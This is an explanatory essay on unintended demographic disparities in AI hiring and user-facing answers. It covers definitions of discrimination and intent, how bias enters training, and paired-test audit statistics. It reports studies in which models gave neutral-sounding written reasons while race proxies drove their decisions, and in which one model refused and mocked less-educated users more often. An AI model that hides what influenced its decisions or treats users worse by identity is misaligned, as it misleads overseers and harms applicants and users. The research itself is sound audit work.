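# Discrimination without intent: when AI systems treat demographic groups differently

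## What do discrimination, intent and disparity mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes give systematically different outputs to, or about, people of different demographic groups, though nobody intended this. Such a difference is a disparity, whatever its cause and whether or not anything is wrong with it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about when an unintended disparity counts as discrimination. The disagreement matters in practice in hiring, where many employers now use AI to sort applicants.

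Suppose an employer gives a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives) a job advertisement and a CV, and asks whether to interview the applicant. The employer then submits the same CV with only the name changed. One name is distinctively white in the United States and the other distinctively Black. Over thousands of such pairs, the model answers "yes" more often for one set of names, even though the instructions never mention race.

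Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran almost exactly this test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no". GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The newer models showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names, so the disparity can favour either group.

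When an AI system treats demographic groups differently, we can ask whether its behaviour is discrimination, whether it is wrong, and whether the system holds an attitude towards a group, such as a belief about its members or contempt for them. The answers can differ, though people tend to answer all three questions at once. An employer who decides to fire a woman because she is a woman, and then forgets to give her the notice, has the attitude but has not yet disadvantaged anyone. Someone who will date only men rules out women because of their sex, and many people see nothing wrong with that. A minimum height for a job can exclude most women even if the person who set it never thought about women.

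### A definition without a verdict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition in which an act or rule discriminates against someone if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have.

A decision may disadvantage someone without leaving them worse off overall. A rejected applicant who finds a better job the following week has still lost this interview. Philosophers also disagree about what the person's treatment should be compared with. Some compare it with how other people are treated, and others with how the same person would have been treated without the trait. A paired test comes close to the second comparison because it keeps the CV the same and changes only a sign of race.

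Some philosophers hold that discrimination can be based on any trait. Others require a socially salient trait, meaning one that shapes how people deal with one another across many parts of life, such as race or sex but not eye colour. Still others count only the traits of disadvantaged groups. In the CV example, if social salience is enough, a model that favours Black names can discriminate against white applicants, just as GPT-3.5-turbo could against Black applicants. On the narrower view, only the GPT-3.5-turbo case could count as discrimination.

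"Because of" is the most disputed part. Some philosophers require the trait to be among the discriminator's reasons, while others require only that it explain the disadvantage.

Under the definition, discrimination is not necessarily wrong. In ordinary speech, though, calling an employer's decision discriminatory usually accuses the employer of wrongdoing. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has tried to capture this with a definition under which the label is a good but fallible sign of wrongdoing. Benjamin Eidelson, also a philosopher, would keep the definition separate from the moral inquiry, because a definition adjusted to fit our disapproval can bring in unexamined moral assumptions. Eidelson's approach suits the CV example better, since an auditor can find out whether a model treats applicants worse because of their race without first deciding whether harm, disrespect or social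 meaning makes discrimination wrong.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Suppose an employer fires everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches, without ever thinking about anyone's sex. Women are on average shorter than that, so more women than men lose their jobs. This is indirect discrimination, in which a rule that does not use a trait burdens people who have it more than others. The discrimination would be direct if the rule named women, or if the employer fired an employee because of perceiving her as a woman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference is in how the trait leads to the disadvantage, which in direct discrimination happens through a representation of the trait.

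Intent doesn't determine whether discrimination is direct or indirect. An employer with an unconscious bias can discriminate directly without meaning to, and a misogynist can discriminate indirectly by adopting the height rule to get rid of women. Some cases fit neither category well. If every woman were under 5 feet 10 and every man over it, height would be a perfect proxy for sex, and firing by height would have the same results as firing by sex. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that this belongs in a separate category, neither direct nor indirect discrimination. Philosophers also disagree about rules with a good justification, such as a height standard that firefighters need. Some deny that such a rule discriminates indirectly, while others say that it does but is justified.

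United States law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait) roughly matches direct discrimination, and disparate impact (using a neutral practice with unequal effects) roughly matches indirect discrimination. Legal scholars have mostly placed algorithmic bias in the indirect category. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth think this consensus rests on too narrow an idea of direct discrimination, and that some algorithms in common use may discriminate directly.

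This could happen in the CV example if the model's internal processing identifies a name as a Black name and that lowers the chance of a "yes". A representation of race would then help cause the disadvantage, even though no instruction mentions race. Suppose instead that the model gives lower marks to any name that was rare in its training text, and that more of the Black names were rare. That would look more like the height rule. The two models could produce identical answers, so an auditor could not tell from the answers alone which kind of discrimination had occurred.

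### Four meanings of intent

The term "intent" is no more settled than "discrimination". According to Huq's *What is Discriminatory Intent?* (2018), the US Supreme Court has never given discriminatory intent a single definition and moves among competing conceptions. The term has at least four different meanings.

One sense of intent is hostility, meaning hatred, contempt or a wish to keep a group out. A policy can openly use a trait without hostility. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company policy that restricted women's work around lead to protect children they might later conceive. The Court held that the absence of a malevolent motive did not make the policy neutral.

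Intent can also mean aiming at a disadvantage, which differs from foreseeing one. The U.S. Supreme Court made this distinction in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a state preference for military veterans that disadvantaged women. Legislators could foresee that effect, but the Court held that discriminatory purpose required them to have acted at least partly "because of" it, not merely "in spite of" it. The misogynist who adopts a height rule to exclude women meets this standard, but an employer who adopts the same rule for another purpose and regrets its effect on women does not.

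People also speak of intent when someone takes a trait as a reason. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, describe a direct discriminator as someone who regards a person's protected trait as a factor in favour of treating that person adversely. For example, an employer may dismiss a woman because he expects women of her age to take leave after a pregnancy. Her sex is part of his reason, even if he feels no hostility, has no wish to set women back, and cares only about keeping the office fully staffed.

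Deliberately treating groups differently is not always objectionable. In *Intentional and Unintentional Discrimination*, Dinur imagines a prison warden who gives different clothing to inmates of different groups. This is innocent if the warden does it because the groups have different physical needs, but seriously wrong if the warden does it out of a belief that one group is inferior and should look it. For Dinur, wrongful intentional discrimination requires an agent who means to treat the groups differently and does so partly because of a discriminatory belief.

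The weakest sense is representing the trait, as when a person registers someone's race but does nothing with the information. A trait can also influence behaviour without being a reason for it. Dinur gives the example of a speaker whose unconscious associations make her less friendly to Black people, though she would never consider their race a reason to be unfriendly.

Researchers can look for representations in a language model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged the activations for texts about people of different races and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race. They then shifted the activations along that direction to a neutral midpoint while the model screened CVs. They did the same for gender. Gaps in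 interview rates of up to 12% fell to under 2.5%, which is good evidence that the representations helped produce the gaps. However, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports more demographic associations inside models than appear in their outputs, so representations do not always show in behaviour.

A disparity is unintended if nobody aimed at it or took group membership as a reason for it. This requires more than an absence of hostility. A disparity can be unintended even if the model represents race and gives different answers as a result.

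A claim that discrimination was unintended must also specify whose intent is meant. In the CV example, it could be that of the employer who uses the model (the deployer), the company that built it (the developer) or the model itself. It can be clear that the deployer did not intend to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks included instructions against bias in their hiring prompts, and gaps still appeared once the prompts contained realistic details such as a company's name and culture. A developer may never have tested its model on CVs, but once an audit has exposed a gap, it can no longer call the gap unforeseen. A few developers may supply many deployers. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* (2026) reports that ninety percent of US employers use AI screening tools, most of them from the same few vendors. An employer is capable of intending to discriminate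 even if it did not, but it is not obvious that a language model can have intentions at all.

### How disparities enter a model

If nobody chose the disparity, it may have come from the model's training, which happens in stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers use example answers and ratings of answers to teach it to follow instructions.

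Stereotypes appear early in pre-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. It compared the probabilities each version gave to paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In one small model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 7% or so of pre-training, while the model was acquiring basic language ability. The preference was also stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. This is only a correlation, but it fits the paper's explanation that a model picks up stereotypes by the same process that makes it fluent. Some of the variation was due to chance, since ten models that differed only in their random training seed ended up as much as 19 percentage points apart on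 stereotypes about physical appearance.

The text may also misrepresent the world. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, yet Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online media portray women as younger across occupations. Walsh, writing about the study for UC Berkeley, reports that when the researchers had ChatGPT generate nearly 40,000 CVs, the women in them were 1.6 years younger than the men and had less work experience.

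Post-training can enlarge a disparity. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, using candidate profiles that stated race, gender and disability outright. The advantage for female candidates grew by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages start from a very low base. Before post-training, the models barely responded to anything in a profile, including qualifications, so part of the change is that they began to use the profile. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training left stereotypes mostly unchanged, but they measured which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, which is a different task from making a hiring decision.

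To explain why disabled candidates fare worst, Wang and colleagues point to the safety portion of the post-training data for Olmo 3, a model with open training data. Texts advocating equal standing were 34% rarer for disabled people than for gender groups (women or men) and 40% rarer than for racial groups. This is suggestive, but a comparison of three traits in one model family cannot establish the cause.

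The same kind of side effect occurs with age. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten models with their pre-trained versions and found the finished models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. In Olmo, they traced the shift to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model trains on example answers. That stage also most improved the model's ability to choose applicants by their skills and experience, which is presumably what the developer wanted.

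Human ratings can also introduce bias. Developers often train a separate reward model on people's judgements of answers, and use its scores to train the language model. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnicity biases from human preference data into reward models for images. For text, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a reward model on identical answers to prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The average score was 0.243 higher when the prompt specified white instead of Black. That constant gap is harmless under the training method in question, which compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. But the gap also depended on which prompt an answer was written for. Answers written for the "white" prompt scored 0.331 higher under it than under the "Black" prompt, while answers written for the "Black"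 prompt scored only 0.153 higher under the "white" one. Half the difference between these gaps, about 0.09, is a bonus that each answer gets under its own prompt, so training rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to race.

None of this would affect the two CVs unless something in them indicated the applicant's group, and names do so quite reliably. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, asked models to infer race from names in Florida and North Carolina voter files, and the best result matched voters' self-reported race 84.7% of the time. A model that can do this when asked does not necessarily do it when screening CVs, but the names make it possible.

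Deleting the names from CVs would not remove the information about race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised CVs. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. It served as a proxy, a feature that correlates with a group trait and can stand in for it, and gaps appeared between the groups. Differences in the colleges' prestige could also have contributed to these gaps, but the gaps shrank when the researchers neutralised the race direction, which they had derived from a separate set of texts. The models' written reasoning gave no indication of any of this and offered neutral-sounding grounds for each decision.

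## How are output differences measured, and what do audits find?

A model's written reasons may not reveal what influenced it, so auditors study its decisions, mostly with paired tests, which change only the name or another sign of group membership. Economists had already used this method on human employers. For an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. According to Gao and colleagues, who modelled their own audit on such experiments, the CVs with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. Auditors can test a language model with the same CV thousands of times, because earlier requests don't affect its answers unless someone supplies them, whereas an employer would soon notice near-identical applications.

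### The paired test step by step

The auditor first chooses names. Each should clearly suggest one group, and there should be enough of them that a single unusual name cannot skew the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of CV screening, used 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. The first names came from lists that earlier researchers had built from voter registration and mortgage records, and the surnames came from US census figures. Men and women of the same racial group shared a surname, so only the first name differed between them.

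Everything else in the CV has to stay the same. Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each, with the same education, work history, age and gender within each pair. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and ran an automatic check that rejected any difference outside the details they had deliberately inserted.

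The auditor then submits each version in a separate request, since a model that saw the two CVs side by side might recognise a test. One pair proves little because language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same CV can get a "yes" on one occasion and a "no" on the next. Gao and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always chooses its most likely word, but Keita and colleagues point out that identical requests can still produce different outputs. A careful auditor therefore also submits some unchanged CVs twice, to learn how often the answers differ by chance.

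Finally, the auditor compares the two answers within each pair. This can detect smaller differences than comparing two separate sets of CVs, because strong and weak candidates appear equally often under both kinds of name.

### What 1,000 pairs can show

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of CVs to a model. In each pair, version A has a distinctively white name and version B a distinctively Black one. The model advances both versions in 300 pairs, only A in 100, only B in 40, and neither in 560.

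| | B advances | B does not advance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A advances** | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| **A does not advance** | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| **Total** | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The model advances 40% of the A versions and 34% of the B versions. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group, so here it is 34/40, or 0.85. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. This model passes. (What the rule counts for in law is a separate matter.)

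The paired test sets aside the 860 pairs in which both versions got the same answer, since they don't show which name did better. That leaves 140 pairs. If the name made no difference, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B, and the auditor would expect about 70 of each. The difference between the two counts would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √140, or about 11.8. The actual difference is 100 − 40 = 60, which is about 5.1 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a result that extreme less than once in a million audits.

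Statisticians call this McNemar's test. Gao and colleagues used a squared version with a small correction. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that favour each side, it is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

which comes to about 24.9 in the example and leads to the same conclusion.

The model passes the four-fifths rule even though chance does not explain the disparity, because the ratio measures the relative size of a disparity and ignores the amount of data behind it. With only 50 pairs in the same proportions (15, 5, 2 and 28), the ratio would still be 0.85, but the paired test would give 3/√7, or about 1.1, which chance could easily produce. With enough pairs, however, the paired test can detect a disparity too small to matter much. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Google's Gemma 4 advanced Black names only 0.67 percentage points more often than white ones, but 24,024 pairs were enough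 to rule out chance.

The impact ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of six percentage points gives a ratio of 0.93 if the rates are 90% and 84%, but 0.40 if they are 10% and 4%. The ratio also changes if the auditor counts failures instead of successes. In the example, the model rejects 60% of the A versions and 66% of the B versions, and dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.91. An audit report should therefore give the rates as well as the ratio. It should also give the uncertainty in the gap. Here the gap is six points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.7 to 8.3.

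The table also shows that the model's decision changed with the name in 140 pairs, or 14%, a figure that neither method reports. This is much larger than the net gap of 6 points. Perhaps a Black name helps in some jobs and hurts in others, or the model may be inconsistent. If it changed its answer on 8% of CVs when it received the identical version twice, randomness would produce about 40 pairs in each direction, and the name would account for the remaining 60. Auditors can distinguish between these explanations only by submitting each CV several times.

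None of these figures shows why the name mattered.

### Hiring audits disagree about who is favoured

Audits of hiring decisions no longer all find bias in the same direction. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in Gao and colleagues' audit, favoured white names by almost the same margin as human employers did in an earlier field experiment. Keita and colleagues report that this experiment, by Kline and colleagues, used more than 83,000 job applications and found a gap of 2.1 points. Of the thirteen newer models in the audit, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, from 0.37 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The other four showed no clear gap.

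The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced men at a rate 1.92 points higher than women, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women. The largest gap was 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had no clear gap on race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training first reversed the old preference and then reduced the new one. The sequence of OpenAI models fits this explanation, but the evidence for a general reversal is thin because the audit includes only one model from 2023. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 model, and an employer might leave it on.

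Other audits have also found disparities in favour of women or Black applicants. In their review of the field, Keita and colleagues note that the gaps Karvonen and Marks observed favoured Black and female candidates. They also describe an audit by An and colleagues (2025), in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. An audit that reported averages only by race or only by gender could have missed that combination.

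Keita and colleagues' own results were in the opposite direction. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each CV, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior human-resources expert. In both roles, all five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, besides the name, the male versions had "Mr.", "he/him" and descriptions such as "decisive", while the female versions had words such as "empathetic". These descriptions, rather than the applicant's sex, might explain some or all of the gap.

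To separate the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the wording, the researchers took 300 of the CVs and also tried the male details with the female wording, and the reverse. They left out GPT-3.5 because it was no longer available. In the ordinary recruiter's role, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate by $911 for Mistral, $1,171 for Llama and $1,208 for DeepSeek, but had no clear effect on GPT-4o-mini. In the senior expert's role, these details had a clear effect only on Llama, raising its estimate by $1,731. The male wording raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. The headline gap of 1% to 3% therefore overstates the effect of gender alone, though part of the gap remains for several of the models.

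The conflict with Gao and colleagues may arise because the two teams studied different decisions. In Gao and colleagues' audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced women 2.12 points more often than men. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, a DeepSeek model estimated higher pay when the name line was male. The teams may have used different versions of the model, but the same system could also interview more women and suggest lower salaries for them, so an audit of one decision does not show how a system handles the other.

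Racial differences in salary were less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were statistically significant for GPT-3.5, and none were for Llama.

### AgentFairBench: decisions in hiring, lending and triage

Many older fairness tests graded what a model said, such as whether it chose a stereotyped sentence over a neutral one. A model that does well on such a test may still make unequal decisions. In 2023, Anthropic published DiscrimEval, one of the first large tests of decisions, which varied the demographic details in 70 high-stakes scenarios. It is now mainly of historical interest because the models of that time are long out of date.

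Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, extended the approach to AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. They collected 7,909 decisions from three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and from Llama 3.1 8B. In hiring, the model decided whether to advance a candidate and gave a score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approved or refused a loan and chose an interest band. In medical triage, it decided whether to escalate a case and rated its urgency. Each profile appeared under six kinds of name (white, Black and Hispanic names for men and for women).

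"Action" here means a decision in a form that software could carry out, though none were carried out. Each decision came from a single request. In some conditions, the prompt told the model to reason first, to simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to indicate whether it needed more information.

The most useful result may be the correction of a mistake in the project's own first draft. Suppose a model ignores names, but its scores for the same profile vary from one request to the next. If an auditor collects six scores, one under each name, the gap between the highest and the lowest will usually be larger than the gap between two scores, because six draws give more chances of an extreme value. For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, which is 2.25 times as large. The first draft compared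 the gap across six names with the noise between two identical requests, found a ratio of about 2.4, and read it as a substantial disparity, although the difference in the number of scores explained nearly all of it. In the new data, the old comparison put 32 of 40 results above the noise level. The corrected comparison put only 10 above it, and in most of those the model's noise was too close to zero for the ratio to mean much.

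Morla and colleagues used a second test, which can detect a small difference if it recurs across profiles. They shuffled the name labels among each profile's six scores 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled groups' averages were as far apart as the real ones. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and in each the white male names had the lowest average score, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. These effects are small, at 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the model's own noise.

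No combination in lending or triage passed, but those tests had only twelve profiles each, so they could easily have missed a small disparity. Asking the model to deliberate did not consistently increase disparities.

The impact ratio fell below 0.80 in one of the 34 combinations. When Claude Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of the white male versions and 64.6% of the Black female ones, a ratio of 0.77. Llama's ratio on the same task was 0.97, which passes the rule, even though the shuffling test found a difference in its scores. Morla and colleagues treat the Sonnet result as a screening signal, not as proof about any deployed system, because it is based on 24 invented profiles.

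It is harder to say how far to trust the direction of the difference. White male names came last in both the original half of the hiring profiles and the half that the researchers added later. The researchers put the probability of this at 0.028, by multiplying one in six by one in six. But nobody had predicted which group would come last. If the first half suggested the pattern, only the second half tests it, and the same group would come last there by chance one time in six. A better reason to take the finding seriously is that it agrees with the results for the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit.

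### Do some users get worse answers?

The audits described so far concern people a model assesses for someone else, but a model may also treat its own users differently. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a test for this. A user gives a name in the first message and then asks for something, such as a fairytale. Another model rates whether the responses to male and female names differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes.

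OpenAI still uses the test. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a document that describes the model's safety tests, the company reports using more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in the older GPT-4o-mini. It considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. The estimate depends on that factor of ten, which may not hold for a new model with different weaknesses.

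Audits also test whether models answer less accurately for some groups of users. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, placing a short biography of the user before each one. All three models were less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The drop was smaller on science questions, where it was not statistically significant for GPT-4.

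Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

These results describe models from 2024, although the paper appeared at a conference in March 2026. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they resemble caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with biographies like these.

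Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, used a simpler test that added a single statement, such as "I am a senior citizen", for each of 18 identities. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the misconception questions differed by up to 3.8% between identities. Morla and colleagues' point about ranges applies even more here, because the gap between the best and worst of 18 groups will be wide even if identity has no effect.

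There is some evidence that the differences were more than noise. When Zhang and colleagues removed irrelevant statements of identity before the model answered, the average deviation between identities on those questions fell from 0.89 to 0.15 points, so the statements did change the answers. But the comparison didn't include a phrase unrelated to identity, such as "I am a tea drinker", so we can't tell whether the model responded to who the user was or merely to a few extra words. Telling the models not to rely on the user's identity was an unreliable remedy. It reduced the variation by 73% on a test of general knowledge, but increased it by 32% on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

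*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), the latest work on non-native English, uses prompts without biographies. The researchers took real requests that Chinese speakers had written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate them into English at different levels of skill. They then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A second model rated the prompts from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, organisation, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), and another rated the answers out of five.

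Each one-point improvement in a prompt's quality went with an answer that was 0.04 to 0.14 points better, depending on which quality was measured. A model ten times as large gave answers about 0.21 points better. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised prompts tended to get poorly organised answers. This matters for people who use a model because they find it hard to write well in English.

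Part of this may be unavoidable, because prompts rated low for content had vague ideas or lacked detail, and a vague request is hard to answer well. That doesn't explain the finding about mechanics as easily, because a misspelt request usually contains the same information. When Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings, content, vocabulary and mechanics still had a positive effect, but better grammar went with slightly worse answers. The ratings of the answers are also open to doubt, because the model that produced them agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of 0.55). The prompts were also imitations of non-native English, based on a single first language.

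These studies may show both direct and indirect discrimination. When a biography states that the user is foreign and the answers get worse, a representation of that trait may be producing the disadvantage, which would be direct discrimination. Zhou and colleagues' prompts don't mention any such trait. If a model gives weaker answers to weaker prompts whoever writes them, the discrimination is indirect, and non-native speakers lose out as women do under a height rule. But the model may also infer from the errors that the writer is foreign and answer differently for that reason, and their experiment can't rule this out.

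### Names, prompts and false alarms

Names signal more than race or gender. First names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion, and social class. When Morla and colleagues checked how the names they used came across, impressions of class closely followed race, so a model that prefers the white names may be responding to class. Titles also signal more than gender. In Keita and colleagues' audit, using "Mrs." instead of "Ms." changed the gender gap in GPT-3.5's salary estimates by $570, presumably because "Mrs." indicates marriage.

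An audit may not compare the groups the auditor intended. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's race from the full profile. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A comparison of "white" and "Black" CVs may therefore compare an applicant with no apparent race to one whose race is obvious.

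Using many names helps with a different problem, that a single unusual name may skew the results. Morla and colleagues used only five names per group, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of those particular names. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group.

Results also shift with the wording of the prompt. In one condition, Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary "on the name only", although the request still included the whole CV. When the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, this instruction increased Mistral's gender gap from $2,088 to $4,846 and reduced Llama's from $2,082 to $1,009. Asking the models to act as a senior expert instead of an ordinary recruiter raised Llama's salaries by 7.2% overall and lowered Mistral's by 9.4%, changes several times larger than the gender gaps. In an earlier audit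 by An and colleagues (2024), acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of the prompt.

Gao and colleagues used a single prompt for every model. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the models might have ranked differently with another prompt. An auditor can guard against this by testing many wordings and reporting the range of results.

Testing many models or groups makes false alarms more likely. The usual threshold for statistical significance allows a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If fourteen models had no disparity, the chance that at least one would appear to have one is about 51%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0036 for fourteen models. With this correction, two of the nine models that favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash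 and Grok 4.1 Fast, no longer show a significant gap. The choice of correction can also change the findings. Morla and colleagues report four results that remained significant after correction, but they would have had six under their original plan for counting the tests and three under a stricter method.

Laboratory prompts also leave out much of what happens in real hiring. Gao and colleagues gave their models one candidate at a time, as a set of labelled data fields, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Recruiters often compare applicants, and Keita and colleagues cite evidence that models which pass explicit tests of bias can still show stereotypes when choosing between two candidates. Their own prompts named no vacancy, employer or budget, all of which normally affect a salary.

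Even an accurate measurement of scores would not show how many people a disparity affects, because that depends on where an employer sets the cut-off. A difference of two points in a hundred changes few decisions if most applicants score far above or below the cut-off, but it decides who gets an interview if hundreds of them score close to it.

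## Can a system discriminate if nobody intends it?

Suppose an audit finds that a hiring model advances the same CV less often under a distinctively Black name, though neither the developer nor the employer wanted this. On the generic definition, this is discrimination only if applicants are disadvantaged "because of" their race. Philosophers interpret "because of" in different ways, and on one reading software can hardly discriminate at all.

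### Reasons and causes

On the motivational reading, people discriminate only if they believe the victim has the trait and treat this as a reason to disadvantage the victim. The belief may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an employer who fires someone for being a woman commits sex discrimination even if the employee is not a woman. The employer could even think women morally superior to men and still treat an employee's sex as a reason to dismiss her.

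On the explanatory reading, the trait only has to be part of what caused the disadvantage. The standard check is the "but for" test, in which we ask whether the disadvantage would still have occurred if the victim had lacked the trait and everything else had been the same. A paired test is an attempt to carry out this thought experiment.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025) that a machine-learning system has no genuine reasons, meaning considerations that it takes to bear on how to act. So it will almost never discriminate by proxy on the motivational reading unless a person instructed it to, but it easily can on the explanatory reading. A defender of the motivational reading could still argue that some of what happens inside such a system is close enough to acting for a reason, and Hellman leaves that question open.

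Since the choice of reading comes close to deciding the matter for machines, it is best to test the two readings on people first.

### Unconscious bias, double causes and remote causes

Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, choosing between Jane, who is white, and Jamal, who is Black. Jack sincerely rejects race as a factor, but he unconsciously perceives Jamal as less qualified because of his race, and hires Jane. Jack's reason was qualifications, so he did not discriminate by race on the motivational reading, but he did on the explanatory reading, because Jamal's race affected how Jack judged his qualifications. Holroyd (2015) discusses the same pattern in experiments where people who profess egalitarian values recommend candidates differently depending on the name on a CV. These people don't intend to discriminate, and the candidate's race is not their motivating reason.

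Jamal does seem to have lost the job because of his race. Eidelson tries to save the motivational reading by suggesting that an unconscious representation can serve as a tacit reason. But that would make conscious and unconscious discrimination the same kind of act, even though people seem more responsible for the conscious kind.

Dinur distinguishes intentional from unintentional discrimination. In intentional discrimination, a person treats the content of a discriminatory belief as a reason for what she does, and would give it as her reason if asked. She doesn't need to plan or reflect, so a shopkeeper who shouts "Roma out!" on the spur of the moment at a customer she takes to be Roma acts intentionally. In unintentional discrimination, a discriminatory mental state merely influences the person to behave as if she held such a belief. In Dinur's example, a police officer mistakes an ambiguous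 object for a gun because the man holding it is Black, and her reason for shooting him is that she thinks he has a gun.

This fits human bias well, but it's hard to apply to a language model, because even unintentional discrimination begins with a mental state. Dinur leaves open whether that state is a belief, an association between concepts or something else. If the associations a model has learned from text count as mental states, the model can discriminate unintentionally in Dinur's sense; otherwise, it can only produce the same pattern of behaviour. Asking the model for its reasons won't settle this, because the models Karvonen and Marks tested gave neutral-sounding grounds for their decisions, as Jack would.

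Cases with two sufficient causes are a problem for the explanatory reading. Suppose an employer fires a woman because she is a woman, but a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for giving trade secrets to a competitor. She would have lost her job whatever her sex, so the firing is not discrimination under the "but for" test, although the employer plainly discriminated. Under the motivational reading, it is correctly classified as discrimination.

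Audits can miss discrimination in the same way. If a model marks an applicant down for his name, but he also lacks a licence that the job requires, he will be rejected even if the name is changed. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, both versions of the CV got the same answer in 860. The name may have counted against the applicant in many of those pairs without altering the outcome. An auditor can detect some of these cases by comparing the model's scores, but not by comparing its decisions alone.

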